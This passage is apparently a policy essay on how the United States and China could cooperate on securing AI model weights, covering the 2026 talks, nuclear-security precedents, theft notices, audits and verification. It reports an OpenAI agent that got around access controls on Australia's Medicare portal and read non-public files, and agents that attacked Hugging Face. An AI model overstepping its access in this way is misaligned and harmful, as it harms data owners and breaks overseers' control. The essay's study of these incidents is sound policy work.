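RAND argues that a lead of even a few months could be an important advantage, especially if progress speeds up, though it accepts that there is some truth in the objection that Chinese researchers will discover most of the same techniques anyway. It therefore prefers non-technical subjects, such as risk management, the thresholds at which a capability becomes worrying, and incident reporting. The United States might even learn something about incident reporting, since all three of China's regulations on AI systems at the time required some form of it.

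Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, are more open to technical work. They compare four areas of safety research by four risks of cooperating with a rival. They consider research on verification methods and shared protocols more suitable than tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, which involve national security information that could leak to the other side. This makes sense for weight security, because a method of checking a rival's claims is only useful if both sides trust it, and they are more likely to trust one they developed together.

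### Reasons to hold back

Security measures that stop a foreign agency from copying a model can also stop it from learning that the model exists. A government that helped a rival isolate its networks and catch insiders who leak secrets would then know less about the rival's progress, and might have to plan for the worst.

Sharing security methods can also reveal their weaknesses. An adviser who explains how to catch an employee copying weights has to describe what the monitoring looks for, and a spy can work out from that what it misses. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials recommend talks on AI safety because the talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives any Chinese official who reads it a good reason to say as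 little as possible.

A country with a strong lead and strong security might also think it doesn't need to cooperate. If its own models are well guarded and its rival's are much less capable, a thief can't get a model as good as the leader's from either country. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, seems to put most of his trust in the lead. In June he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" for America on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In November he described the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

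The United States leads in AI but, judging by the press reports and Anthropic's own admission, its models are not secure. It would lose that lead to anyone who stole its best model.

It is also unclear how large a lead would be enough. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needs to be before it can slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and American policy suggests "the larger, the better". Putting off cooperation until the lead is comfortable may therefore delay it indefinitely.

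However, a lead can help talks start. Bessent said in May that Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails because the United States was ahead. Chan said Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve discussions, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

### Security and sabotage

One well-known proposal depends on rivals being able to attack each other's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls it "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. Since every state knows this, none should try. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the leading AI powers are already in this position, because sabotage is relatively easy, with methods ranging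 from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres.

The same strategy also includes non-proliferation, or keeping dangerous AI capabilities away from rogue actors. This requires models that are hard to steal, while its deterrence depends on rivals being able to damage AI projects easily.

The two requirements are partly compatible. Some defences, such as isolated networks and careful checks on suppliers, hinder thieves and saboteurs equally. However, access rules don't stop a missile, and limits on how much data leaves a data centre slow a thief but do nothing against an intruder who only wants to corrupt a training run.

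The conflict therefore depends on how strong the defences are. If every developer reached SL3, mutual sabotage would remain about as easy as before, because SL3 isn't designed to stop a capable state, and sabotaging a rival's most important AI project would be a top priority for such a state. The conflict would be real at SL5, because a state that could no longer damage a project quietly would have to choose between accepting its rival's success and bombing a data centre. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right about deterrence, very strong security could make a crisis more dangerous.

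But leaving weaknesses open to preserve deterrence is risky too. An intruder with enough access to wreck a training run can often also copy the model, and a criminal group may find the same way in. Deterrence also requires each state to see roughly what the other is building. Assurances could help if they gave a rival enough information to rule out a bid for dominance without showing it how to break in.

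### The talks of 2026

The current talks date from Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. During the visit, Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Preventing such exploitation is the common interest in the bottom row of the table, and Bessent's statement is the closest either government has come to naming it as a subject for joint work.

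In September, American and Chinese teams discussed AI alongside trade. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that they agreed to continue the talks and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from China's Xinhua, describes the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls this the countries' first AI dialogue, although officials had also met in Geneva in 2024, under President Biden.

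A few days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, the leaders approved the idea. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh, in a three-sentence entry. The two sides will hold a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, meet next in November, and establish a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

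The American version was similar, apart from the name. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) therefore refers to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, added that the leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to PTI's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

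By late October the two sides were discussing whether cooperation on AI could be one outcome of the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he hoped and expected that the countries would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He repeated that they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents. He also said "we should harbor no illusions" about their differences, as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

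His plan to exchange testing practices faces the problem that Bucknall and colleagues describe. General advice on organising a test is fairly harmless, but the details of a test for weapons-related abilities are among the riskiest things to share.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for closer coordination on safety risks and says that AI must always remain under human control. The article does not mention the incident channel or a session of the dialogue.

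The Americans described more. Bessent said on 20 November that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions. VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The same day, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At the summit, he had said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

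The table compares the American statements with China's September list, Wang's remarks and Xinhua's report from Shenzhen.

| Subject | American officials | Chinese official accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI | Yes | Yes |
| Channel for AI incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Keeping models from non-state groups | A planned protocol (Bessent, May) | Jointly preventing "misuse and abuse" (Wang, September) |
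| Exchange of testing practices | Expected (Bessent, November) | Not mentioned |
| Humans in military decisions | Agreed (Bessent, November) | Only that AI must stay under human control |
| "Joint guardrails" | Yes, without details (Trump, November) | Not mentioned |
| Theft of models | Not mentioned as a subject for the talks | Not mentioned |

Only the first two entries clearly match on both sides. The others may be real agreements that Beijing prefers not to publicise, or Washington's optimistic reading of a friendly conversation. A foreign ministry or a developer would be unwise to rely on them yet.

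### Does model theft come up?

Neither government has said publicly that the incident channel covers stolen models. Before the Shenzhen meeting, the investor Stephen Wu told AFP that the real questions were how the text would define an "incident" and who would be at each end of the line. His first example of what the definition might include was a stolen model.

GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from a Geneva security policy centre, suggests that a common definition of a serious incident could cover, among other events, the unauthorised removal of model weights. Under its proposal, companies would have about 72 hours to report such an incident. Bessent's planned protocol on non-state groups would be incomplete without weight security.

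Rival states may find it easier to begin by cooperating on incidents with AI agents. Khalid (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances*, points out that no Chinese model, laboratory or engineer was involved when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The same was true earlier in the year, when a swarm of the company's agents posted roughly 18,000 messages on an abandoned German software wiki. If agents like these got into Chinese infrastructure, Washington would urgently want to convince Beijing that it hadn't ordered an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thinks a hotline could help in such a case. Either government could use it without admitting to spying.

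Theft is more awkward to discuss because of the dispute over distillation. American officials already describe Chinese companies' distillation of American models as theft, and Beijing rejects the charge. If Washington proposed "model theft" as an agenda item, Beijing might well take it as the same accusation. Negotiators could avoid this by referring only to the unauthorised copying of weights, which would exclude distillation.

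So far the dispute hasn't stopped the talks. The American agencies published their advisory about six Chinese developers on 8 September, and the two governments were discussing an alert system less than two weeks later. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), but the leaders met anyway. Bessent said they did not discuss a recent spying allegation, which Beijing calls groundless, involving the former head of the chipmaker Nvidia.

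This suggests that both governments can keep talking about AI while they argue over chips and copying, partly by leaving out the most contentious subjects. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group says that both sides may prefer to build trust by starting with something relatively easy, such as farm trade. This is sensible, but it could keep model security off the agenda for a long time. The pressure also affects third countries. In June the United States briefly stopped foreign citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5, according to the Chinese-language *World Journal*, so friendly governments that wanted to prepare their defences with those models had to wait as well.

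Even if both sides agreed to report thefts, the victim's government would face a difficult choice each time about whether to warn the other country. In the first days after a break-in, investigators often don't know whether criminals or a foreign state did it. A prompt warning would help the other country protect its networks if criminals had the model, but if that country's own intelligence service had stolen it, the service would learn that the theft had been discovered.

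## What assurances could one state give another?

Governments have faced a similar problem with nuclear material. A group that stole highly enriched uranium in one country could use it in a bomb anywhere, so every state has a stake in how well the others guard theirs. But no state wants to describe its guards, locks and alarms to foreigners, because the description would help a thief. Over several decades, states have found ways to give each other some confidence in their security anyway, mostly through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

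### How states reassure each other about nuclear material

The IAEA cannot order a country to improve its guards. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025*, responsibility for nuclear security within a country "rests entirely with that State".

The main treaty is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material. An amendment agreed in 2005 extended its duties from nuclear material in international transport to nuclear facilities and material in domestic use. In April 2025, Mongolia became the 138th country to join the amendment, the IAEA reports. The original Convention has 165 parties, according to an IAEA text carried by Energy Jobline (2025), so 27 have not accepted the wider duties.

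Article 6 of the Convention requires a state to protect whatever another state tells it in confidence, but no state has to supply information that would endanger its own security or the protection of its material (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). Intelligence services would probably insist on the same exemption in an agreement about AI. That would be reasonable, though a state with poor security could also use it to avoid awkward questions.

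The treaty's principles are general, and the details are in a set of IAEA recommendations, INFCIRC/225. The *Guide for Implementation and Building Confidence*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, explains that the recommendations cover guarding material, accounting for it and vetting staff. They also call for a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers that the defences must stop. RAND's security levels for model weights use the same idea.

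INFCIRC/225 is only guidance, but in October 2014 the Netherlands and 34 other countries sent the IAEA a joint statement promising to follow IAEA guidance, according to the White House's *Update on Joint Statement on Strengthening Nuclear Security Implementation*. In the statement, which the IAEA circulated as INFCIRC/869, the countries also promised to assess their own security, host outside reviews periodically and act on the results, and make sure the people in charge are competent. The IAEA lists the United States, Britain, France and Israel among them, and Switzerland added its name in 2020. NTI considers the statement one of the most important results of the 2014 Nuclear Security Summit because it turned optional guidance into a commitment.

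The joint statement was also quicker, going from the summit to the IAEA's members within a year, whereas the amendment took from 2005 until May 2016 to enter into force. A political promise is easier to break than a treaty, but an open model may match the best of today's guarded models within months, so a treaty that took eleven years would come far too late to protect that model.

The closest thing to an inspection is a visit from the IAEA's International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS), which sends a team of international experts to countries that request one. The host chooses among five subjects, including national regulation, nuclear facilities and computer security. The visit is confidential. More than 60 countries have hosted a mission since 1996, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening Global Nuclear Security Through IPPAS Missions* (2025). If the host agrees, the IAEA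 adds good practices from the visit to a database of more than 500, which only countries' designated contacts can open.

A state can also publish a good deal without helping a thief. NTI suggests publishing laws and licensing rules, the regulator's annual reports, the number of certified security staff, and an outline of a review's findings with the sensitive parts removed. A government could do the same for its AI developers if it had a regulator and had carried out a review.

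### What the nuclear assurances leave out

Most weapons-usable material is outside these arrangements. In 2015, NTI's *Bridging the Military Nuclear Materials Gap* counted 83% of it as military and therefore not subject to international standards and reviews. In a separate proposal, NTI asked states to protect military material at least as well as comparable civilian material. States could do this without letting foreigners into weapons sites, but other states would then have to trust them.

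An AI agreement could have the same gap. Armed forces and intelligence services want to use the most capable models, and a government might declare any model they use a military matter. The agreement would then exclude the models that most need protection.

The civilian side has gaps as well. NTI found no mechanism for holding a country accountable for lax security. By the IAEA's count, 60 of the first 100 IPPAS missions went to Europe and two to North America. The number of missions is a poor guide to how safe bomb material is, because the teams look at other radioactive material too. The hundredth mission went to Zambia in 2023, and an IPPAS team visited a cancer hospital in Lusaka that year.

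Assurances can also weaken over time. NTI publishes an index that scores countries on nuclear security. In an edition published after 2020, 11 countries with weapons-usable material scored lower than before on the "International Assurances" indicator. According to NTI, the median overall score for countries with such material fell by 2.5 points, the first fall in the index's history. NTI campaigns for stronger nuclear security and chose what to measure, but a fall on a scale it applied consistently is still a bad sign.

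### Why model weights are harder

An operator who keeps careful accounts of uranium will eventually notice if some is missing, and a smuggler risks setting off a radiation detector at the border. Someone who steals a model's weights can leave the original in place and send a copy abroad over the internet. A government could therefore report in good faith that every dangerous model in the country was accounted for while a foreign gang was running a copy of one.

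Private companies hold the model weights. They also run many nuclear plants, but they need a licence to do so, which means a regulator knows who they are and what they keep on site. An American company needs no federal licence to train a frontier model, so the US government may know little more about the company's defences than a foreign government does. That would leave it unable to give other states assurances about them.

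There is also no agreed inventory of dangerous models. NTI could calculate that international arrangements covered 17% of weapons-usable material because an estimate of the total existed. Nobody could calculate a similar figure for AI, since developers keep new models private for a while before release and may never release some.

Reviews would also have to be more frequent than IPPAS missions, of which the IAEA completed five in the year to June 2025. A well-run uranium store may change little between visits, but a frontier developer can replace its best model, its suppliers and much of its computing within a year. Reviewers would do better to examine how a company manages security in general than how it protects one model.

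AI is in one respect easier to cover by international agreement than radioactive material, which is in hospitals and factories all over the world. Only a small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, train frontier models, so an agreement among a few governments could cover most of these developers.

### Claims, audits and visits

The simplest assurance is a public statement of the security level a developer claims to have reached. Other states learn which attackers the developer believes it can stop, but almost nothing about how. The statement can still help a thief choose among developers, because a public claim of SL2 suggests that the developer may not be able to stop attackers more capable than those SL2 covers.

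Such a statement can easily mislead. A company might claim SL3 for its main data centre while a cloud provider holds another copy of the model under weaker protection. To be useful, the statement should name the standard, the date, the models and sites covered, and the assessor. For example, a government might announce that in November an outside assessor found 240 of RAND's 262 SL3 controls working at every site that held a certain model. (The 240 is invented.) The government should not publish which 22 were missing.

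If several governments made statements like this, silence from the others would start to look suspicious. That would put some pressure on governments whose developers are poorly protected, though it would also tempt them to exaggerate.

A confidential exchange can go further. Two governments could compare the standards they use, which would reveal almost nothing, since RAND's controls are already public. They could then exchange audit summaries that describe the kinds of weakness an auditor found and how quickly the company dealt with them. This is better evidence of good management than a claimed security level. But a list of unfixed weaknesses would also show the recipient how to attack the company. Rivals would probably share only weaknesses that have already been fixed, while close allies might share more.

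An audit summary can mislead if the auditor wants to please the company. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (Project Syndicate, October 2026), Lee and Hedlin recommend that an industry body or government agency choose and pay the auditors. This would remove one conflict of interest, but the government would still decide what to leave out of the summary it sends abroad.

An invited peer review on the IPPAS model would let foreign experts check whether the controls work. They could, for example, ask an engineer to show how she gets permission to copy a file. A review would tell the recipient more than any other assurance, but it would also expose the most, because a reviewer may report to an intelligence service or join one later. The host could reduce this risk by accepting reviewers only from countries it trusts, or by starting with staff vetting and national rules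 and leaving out network design. Technical checks might also reduce how much reviewers need to see.

The host would also choose what the visitors saw, and would probably show them its best site. A country gets credit for hosting an IPPAS mission even if the team finds serious faults, because the IAEA announces missions in press releases, subject to confidentiality. A foreign government should give more weight to a follow-up visit, which can check whether the host acted on the advice. Only 22 of the first 100 IPPAS missions were follow-ups.

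### Prompt notice, and the Medicare breach

A government could promise to notify other states promptly when one of its developers has a model stolen or loses control of one. This would be useful even between states that would never let in each other's experts, because the recipient would learn that there is a danger and roughly what kind. But the notifying government would reveal the failure, and perhaps something about how the developer detected it. Governments may also take a year without notices as stronger evidence of security than it is, since thefts can go undetected.

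A 2026 case shows how notification can go wrong even between friendly countries. OpenAI had assigned research on Australian medical spending to an internal AI agent that lacked the usual safeguards. On 18 June the agent got around the access controls on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme. It read non-public files and wrote to an internal server, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*. The portal held aggregate figures, and neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

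OpenAI discovered the breach in August during a review of its agents' past activity, which it undertook partly because they had attacked Hugging Face in July. It told the Australian government on 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from almost 100 pages of messages tabled in parliament. The timeline uses Australian time, so it dates the breach to early on 19 June.

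| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices the breach | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI knows but has not told Australia | 12 August at the latest to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| The warning travels from an agency's inbox to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have cut the 29 days to 3, and the total from 92 days to 66. Most of the delay would have remained, because the 72 hours start only when somebody notices the breach. The government's own systems also missed it, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would look into why (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

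OpenAI's email was fairly good. It explained what the model had done, listed what the company had found no evidence of, and offered a briefing with supporting evidence. But the company sent it to an address for public reports of security flaws, and the agency's staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the national cyber centre that day.

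Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports him saying that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* quotes him as saying the company had since learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information". OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, which Kwon said had allowed it to warn the state of New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours. That is a great improvement, but it is one case and the company's own account.

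Warning victims was easier in the Medicare case than it would be after a theft of model weights. The agent had broken into a particular server, so OpenAI could work out whom to tell. A developer whose weights are stolen doesn't know who the victims will be, and can't realistically contact every hospital and electricity company in the world. It needs a government that can warn other governments, and each of those governments needs an office that will read the warning the same day.

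### What a theft notice should contain

A first notice could be quite short. This one is invented:

> Someone has probably stolen a complete copy of a model's weights from a developer in our country. The copying took place between 10 February and 1 March, and the developer discovered it on 3 March. The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in common server software without human help. We expect the thief to remove the model's safeguards. We do not know who has the copy or whether they can run it. The thief may not know that we have noticed, so please restrict this notice to people who need it until 6 March. The attached list shows which software to update first. Our duty officer is available at any hour and will send an update tomorrow.

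The recipient can use the two dates for the copying to work out how long the thief may already have had the model. The word "complete" matters because a thief may be unable to run part of a model. The description of the capability is more useful than the model's name, since an official in another country may never have heard of the model but will know what to do about server software. If the model could help someone make a biological weapon, advice for health agencies and companies that sell synthetic DNA would replace the list of software.

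The word "probably" is there because a developer that waits for certainty may wait weeks. Some warnings will therefore be wrong, and the sender should withdraw those just as promptly. After too many false alarms, recipients will stop reading the notices carefully.

The notice leaves out how the thief got in. The recipient doesn't need to know that to protect its hospitals, and the details might help someone else repeat the theft. An exception would be a weakness in a supplier that the recipient's own developers also use, because they would need to hear about it quickly.

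The notice also doesn't name a suspect, so the sender can warn a country without accusing it, even if that country's own intelligence service may be the thief. The sender might reasonably delay the notice by a day so the developer can shut the intruder out first, in case that service is guilty. Waiting until investigators identify the thief could take months.

States already report thefts of nuclear and other radioactive material to the IAEA. Its database held 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, including 730 thefts or attempted thefts, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). In the past decade, nearly 70% of the thefts took place during authorised transport. A country with only a few thefts could hardly have seen that pattern on its own. Several recent incidents suggest that suppliers are the main weak point for AI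 developers, and a shared record of thefts might show whether they are.

Tsinghua CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposes that China and the United States begin by addressing misuse by non-state actors and develop confidence-building measures to reduce cyber incidents that involve AI. A warning that criminals may have a stolen model would fit this proposal well.

### A government can only pass on what it knows

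The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September connects two governments, but AI developers have the information about incidents. Lee and Hedlin argue that the channel can't work until each government can get that information from its own developers.

A notice of theft helps only if the developer detects the theft and tells its government, that government tells the other one, and the recipient gets the warning to the right people. Suppose, for illustration, that developers report only about 30% of the thefts they detect, and that each of the other steps succeeds 80% of the time. A useful warning would then follow 15% of thefts. If both governments did their part perfectly, the figure would rise only to 24%. If a law instead raised the developers' reporting rate to 90%, it would rise to 46%.

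According to Lee and Hedlin, no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report security incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Some US states have reporting laws, but federal bills have stalled in Congress. The White House Accord commits its signatories to finding and fixing security problems but not to telling a regulator about them. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force is working on ways to report breaches and hacks, but it isn't a regulator, so another body would have to make its recommendations binding.

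The US government also has few people to interpret a report. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the main federal agency for testing AI at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. Yet American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, while British developers released one.

China's government has broad authority over technology companies, but it divides oversight of AI among the Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry, the state planning commission and others. Many of the people with the most technical experience work at private research institutes, which can't demand access to a company's best models or inspect its records. A company might report a theft within hours to an office that didn't understand how serious it was. Lee and Hedlin suggest that the Cyberspace Administration decide what companies must report and that technical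 bodies develop and check the evaluations.

They may be a little too pessimistic about voluntary reporting. A company that has just lost a model has good reasons to call its government, which can investigate and help find the thief. But it also has reasons to wait, including its share price and the risk of lawsuits, and OpenAI took at least 29 days to report a breach that put no patient data at risk. Kwon told the Australian hearing that the company would support mandatory disclosure because it would set "clear expectations".

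### Promises tied to a capability threshold

The most demanding assurance would be a pair of promises about models that don't exist yet. Each state would promise that once one of its developers has a model with an agreed dangerous capability, that developer will meet an agreed security level, such as SL3 or SL4. Each state would then know what to expect from the other before the danger arises. The arrangement also suits cases where security is worth paying for only if the other state pays too, because neither has to act unless both have promised.

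Unlike most of the other assurances, a promise like this reveals to every intelligence service which company has a model worth stealing, because the state announces when a developer has crossed the threshold. The developer should therefore have the stronger defences in place before the announcement, which in practice means starting work when tests suggest that the next model will cross the threshold.

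The threshold could give false assurance. If companies test their own models, a developer that wanted to avoid the expense of stronger security could test late or try less hard to bring out the model's full abilities. Two states might also agree on the term "dangerous cyber capability" but apply it to quite different models.

A Chinese framework offers a starting point for a common definition. Lee and Hedlin describe the framework, by the developer Z.ai and the organisation Concordia, which sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer can safely publish a green model in full. A yellow model calls for a staged release, access for authorised researchers only, or use through the developer's own service while evaluation of the weights continues. The developer suspends the release of a red model until after a review.

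The framework is about release, but it could also determine which weights need guarding, namely those of yellow and red models. A state could promise SL3 protection for every model its developers classify as yellow or red, starting on the day they classify it. This promise would matter more if China began to restrict its best models. Lee and Hedlin report that officials have already visited Chinese laboratories to discuss such restrictions.

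Reciprocal promises would leave out most countries. Australia has no frontier developer whose security it could offer to improve in return, yet the agent broke into Australia's portal. Countries in that position could bargain with other things, such as access to their markets and sites for data centres, and make prompt notice a condition of both.

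## How can a claim of good security be checked without weakening it?

If a government promises to keep its developers' models secure, another government will eventually ask for proof. Giving proof is risky because an inspector who learns enough to judge a developer's defences may also learn enough to defeat them, and may work for whoever is most likely to steal the models.

### What an inspector can't help learning

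The dilemma is much older than AI. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025), a report led from the University of Oxford, calls it the transparency-security tradeoff. Inspectors who visit a military base to check its nuclear weapons may also see the base's weak points. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security forces to attack his regime. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, partly because inspectors would have had to examine the biotechnology industry's trade secrets.

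The tradeoff between verification and security is more severe when inspectors unavoidably learn more than whether the host kept its promise. An inspector can count missiles without finding out how to build one. Model security is close to the severe end because it is hard to judge a developer's defenses without learning something about how to defeat them. The IAEA's confidential, host-controlled reviews avoid this problem, but they are better suited to friendly states than to rivals.

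Negative claims are also much harder to prove than positive ones, as Harack and colleagues explain. A state can show that it has nuclear weapons by exploding one, but it can't easily show that it has none. "Nobody can steal this model" is a negative claim. In other fields, inspectors can partly get around this problem by counting something scarce. If they can account for nearly all of a country's AI chips, for example, few are left for secret training. Counting doesn't work for stolen weights, because a thief copies them and leaves the originals in place.

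Most research on checking AI agreements also concerns promises other than weight security. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a plain-language version of a longer study by two researchers at the American institute, lists what governments would need to know to police limits on AI development: where the chips are, how people use them, and what the resulting models can do. None of this information would show whether the weights are secure. A state that wants to check weight security therefore has to adapt methods designed for other purposes.

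### Audits, shallow and deep

The most familiar method is an independent audit. An auditor could work through RAND's 262 controls for SL3 and report how many are in place, but a foreign government would also want to know how thoroughly the auditor checked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this thoroughness. The cost estimates for these levels are rough.

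| Level | Length and cost | What auditors can see | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | One AI system, mostly from outside, and a little internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Internal documents, samples of logs, staff in several departments | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
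| AAL-3 | Years; several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision they ask about | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus unannounced inspections, tests on hardware, and several independent audit teams | Entirely new ways of cheating |

Audits at the lower two levels can catch carelessness, but only those at the upper two aim to detect deception. At AAL-1 the auditors largely take the company's word. At AAL-2 they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but they still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. According to Brundage and colleagues, a very sceptical party would not rely on even an AAL-3 result when the stakes were very high. A rival government is among the most sceptical readers an audit could have, so it would want AAL-4. Brundage and colleagues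 call this level "treaty-grade" and think it might one day be necessary for checking cooperation between the United States and China.

No one can yet carry out an audit at that level. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become possible by mid-2026, AAL-3 perhaps in early 2027, and AAL-4 perhaps in late 2027. For the last two dates, they assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

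Brundage and colleagues also describe mistakes that auditors can make in a shallow audit, two of which matter greatly for weights. An auditor may find that a company's public service is well defended but overlook the much weaker storage where it keeps the weights. Or the auditor may examine the flagship model but miss a customised copy running in a customer's own data centre. Both findings would be accurate but would badly mislead a foreign government that relied on them. They therefore want auditors to examine the whole company. They also want findings to expire automatically when something important changes, since an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

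A deep audit requires a developer to tell outsiders a great deal. Companies already do this with financial auditors and potential buyers, and Brundage and colleagues borrow several of the usual precautions. Auditors can work on the developer's premises or on monitored laptops, under contracts that make them liable for leaks. A lead auditor can also divide the work so that no one person learns how all the defences fit together, but a thief may then get in through a gap between two parts that separate auditors each found satisfactory.

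It isn't yet clear how well security audits of AI companies predict breaches. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 experts to set priorities for the field. It calls for studies of whether different assessors reach the same verdict on the same company, and whether companies with good verdicts have fewer breaches. Without such studies, it warns, a developer may learn to satisfy the checklist without becoming much harder to steal from. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers, so they have a commercial interest in more auditing, though the call for these studies is the recommendation least likely to help their sales. They disclose this interest, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias.

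Gekker and colleagues also mention a model from nuclear power, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two inspectors at every operating reactor site full time. They can notice changes that a yearly visitor would miss. A government could do the same at its own frontier developers, but it would be much less willing to let a rival's official work there permanently.

### Reporting only the answer

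Another way to limit what a foreign government learns is to have a third party examine the evidence and report only whether the developer passed. But it is hard for two rivals to find a third party they both trust. Harack and colleagues propose instead a neutral data centre that the states would build, inspect and guard together. Programs would run there on secret data, and both sides could see only the result.

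In a version for weight security, the developer's systems might record every request to copy the weights. Each night the developer would calculate a short string of characters, called a cryptographic commitment, from that day's record and give it to the other government. The string doesn't reveal the record, but if anyone later changed the record, the two would no longer match. Some months later the developer would send the encrypted record to the neutral data centre. There, a program that both sides had examined would check that the record matched the strings and that every copy had the approvals the developer promised. The other government would receive only a yes or a no.

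A yes would prove that nobody had altered the record since the night of the commitment, but not that the record was complete to begin with, because a thief who bypassed the copying system would not appear in it.

In 2025, Harack and colleagues were still calling for a road map towards such a data centre. The nearest working example is software from the non-profit OpenMined that lets one party test another's model while each keeps its own material hidden. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried it, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

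Even yes-or-no answers can reveal too much if the foreign government chooses the questions. Suppose a developer lacks exactly one of the 262 controls, and the government can ask whether the developer has every control in any group it picks. By asking about half of the remaining candidates each time, the government can identify the missing control in at most nine questions. The two sides would therefore have to agree on broad questions in advance.

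### What 30 failed break-ins show

A developer can test its defences by inviting specialists to try to steal the weights, a practice called red-teaming, instead of examining them on paper. A foreign government needs to hear only how many attempts the specialists made and how many succeeded.

If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that 30 independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)³⁰. When p is 10%, this is about 4%, so 30 failures in a row would be surprising if the true success rate were 10% or higher. The result is 5% when p is 9.5%, and statisticians call this value of p the 95% upper bound. Dividing 3 by the number of failed attempts approximates this bound, giving 10% here.

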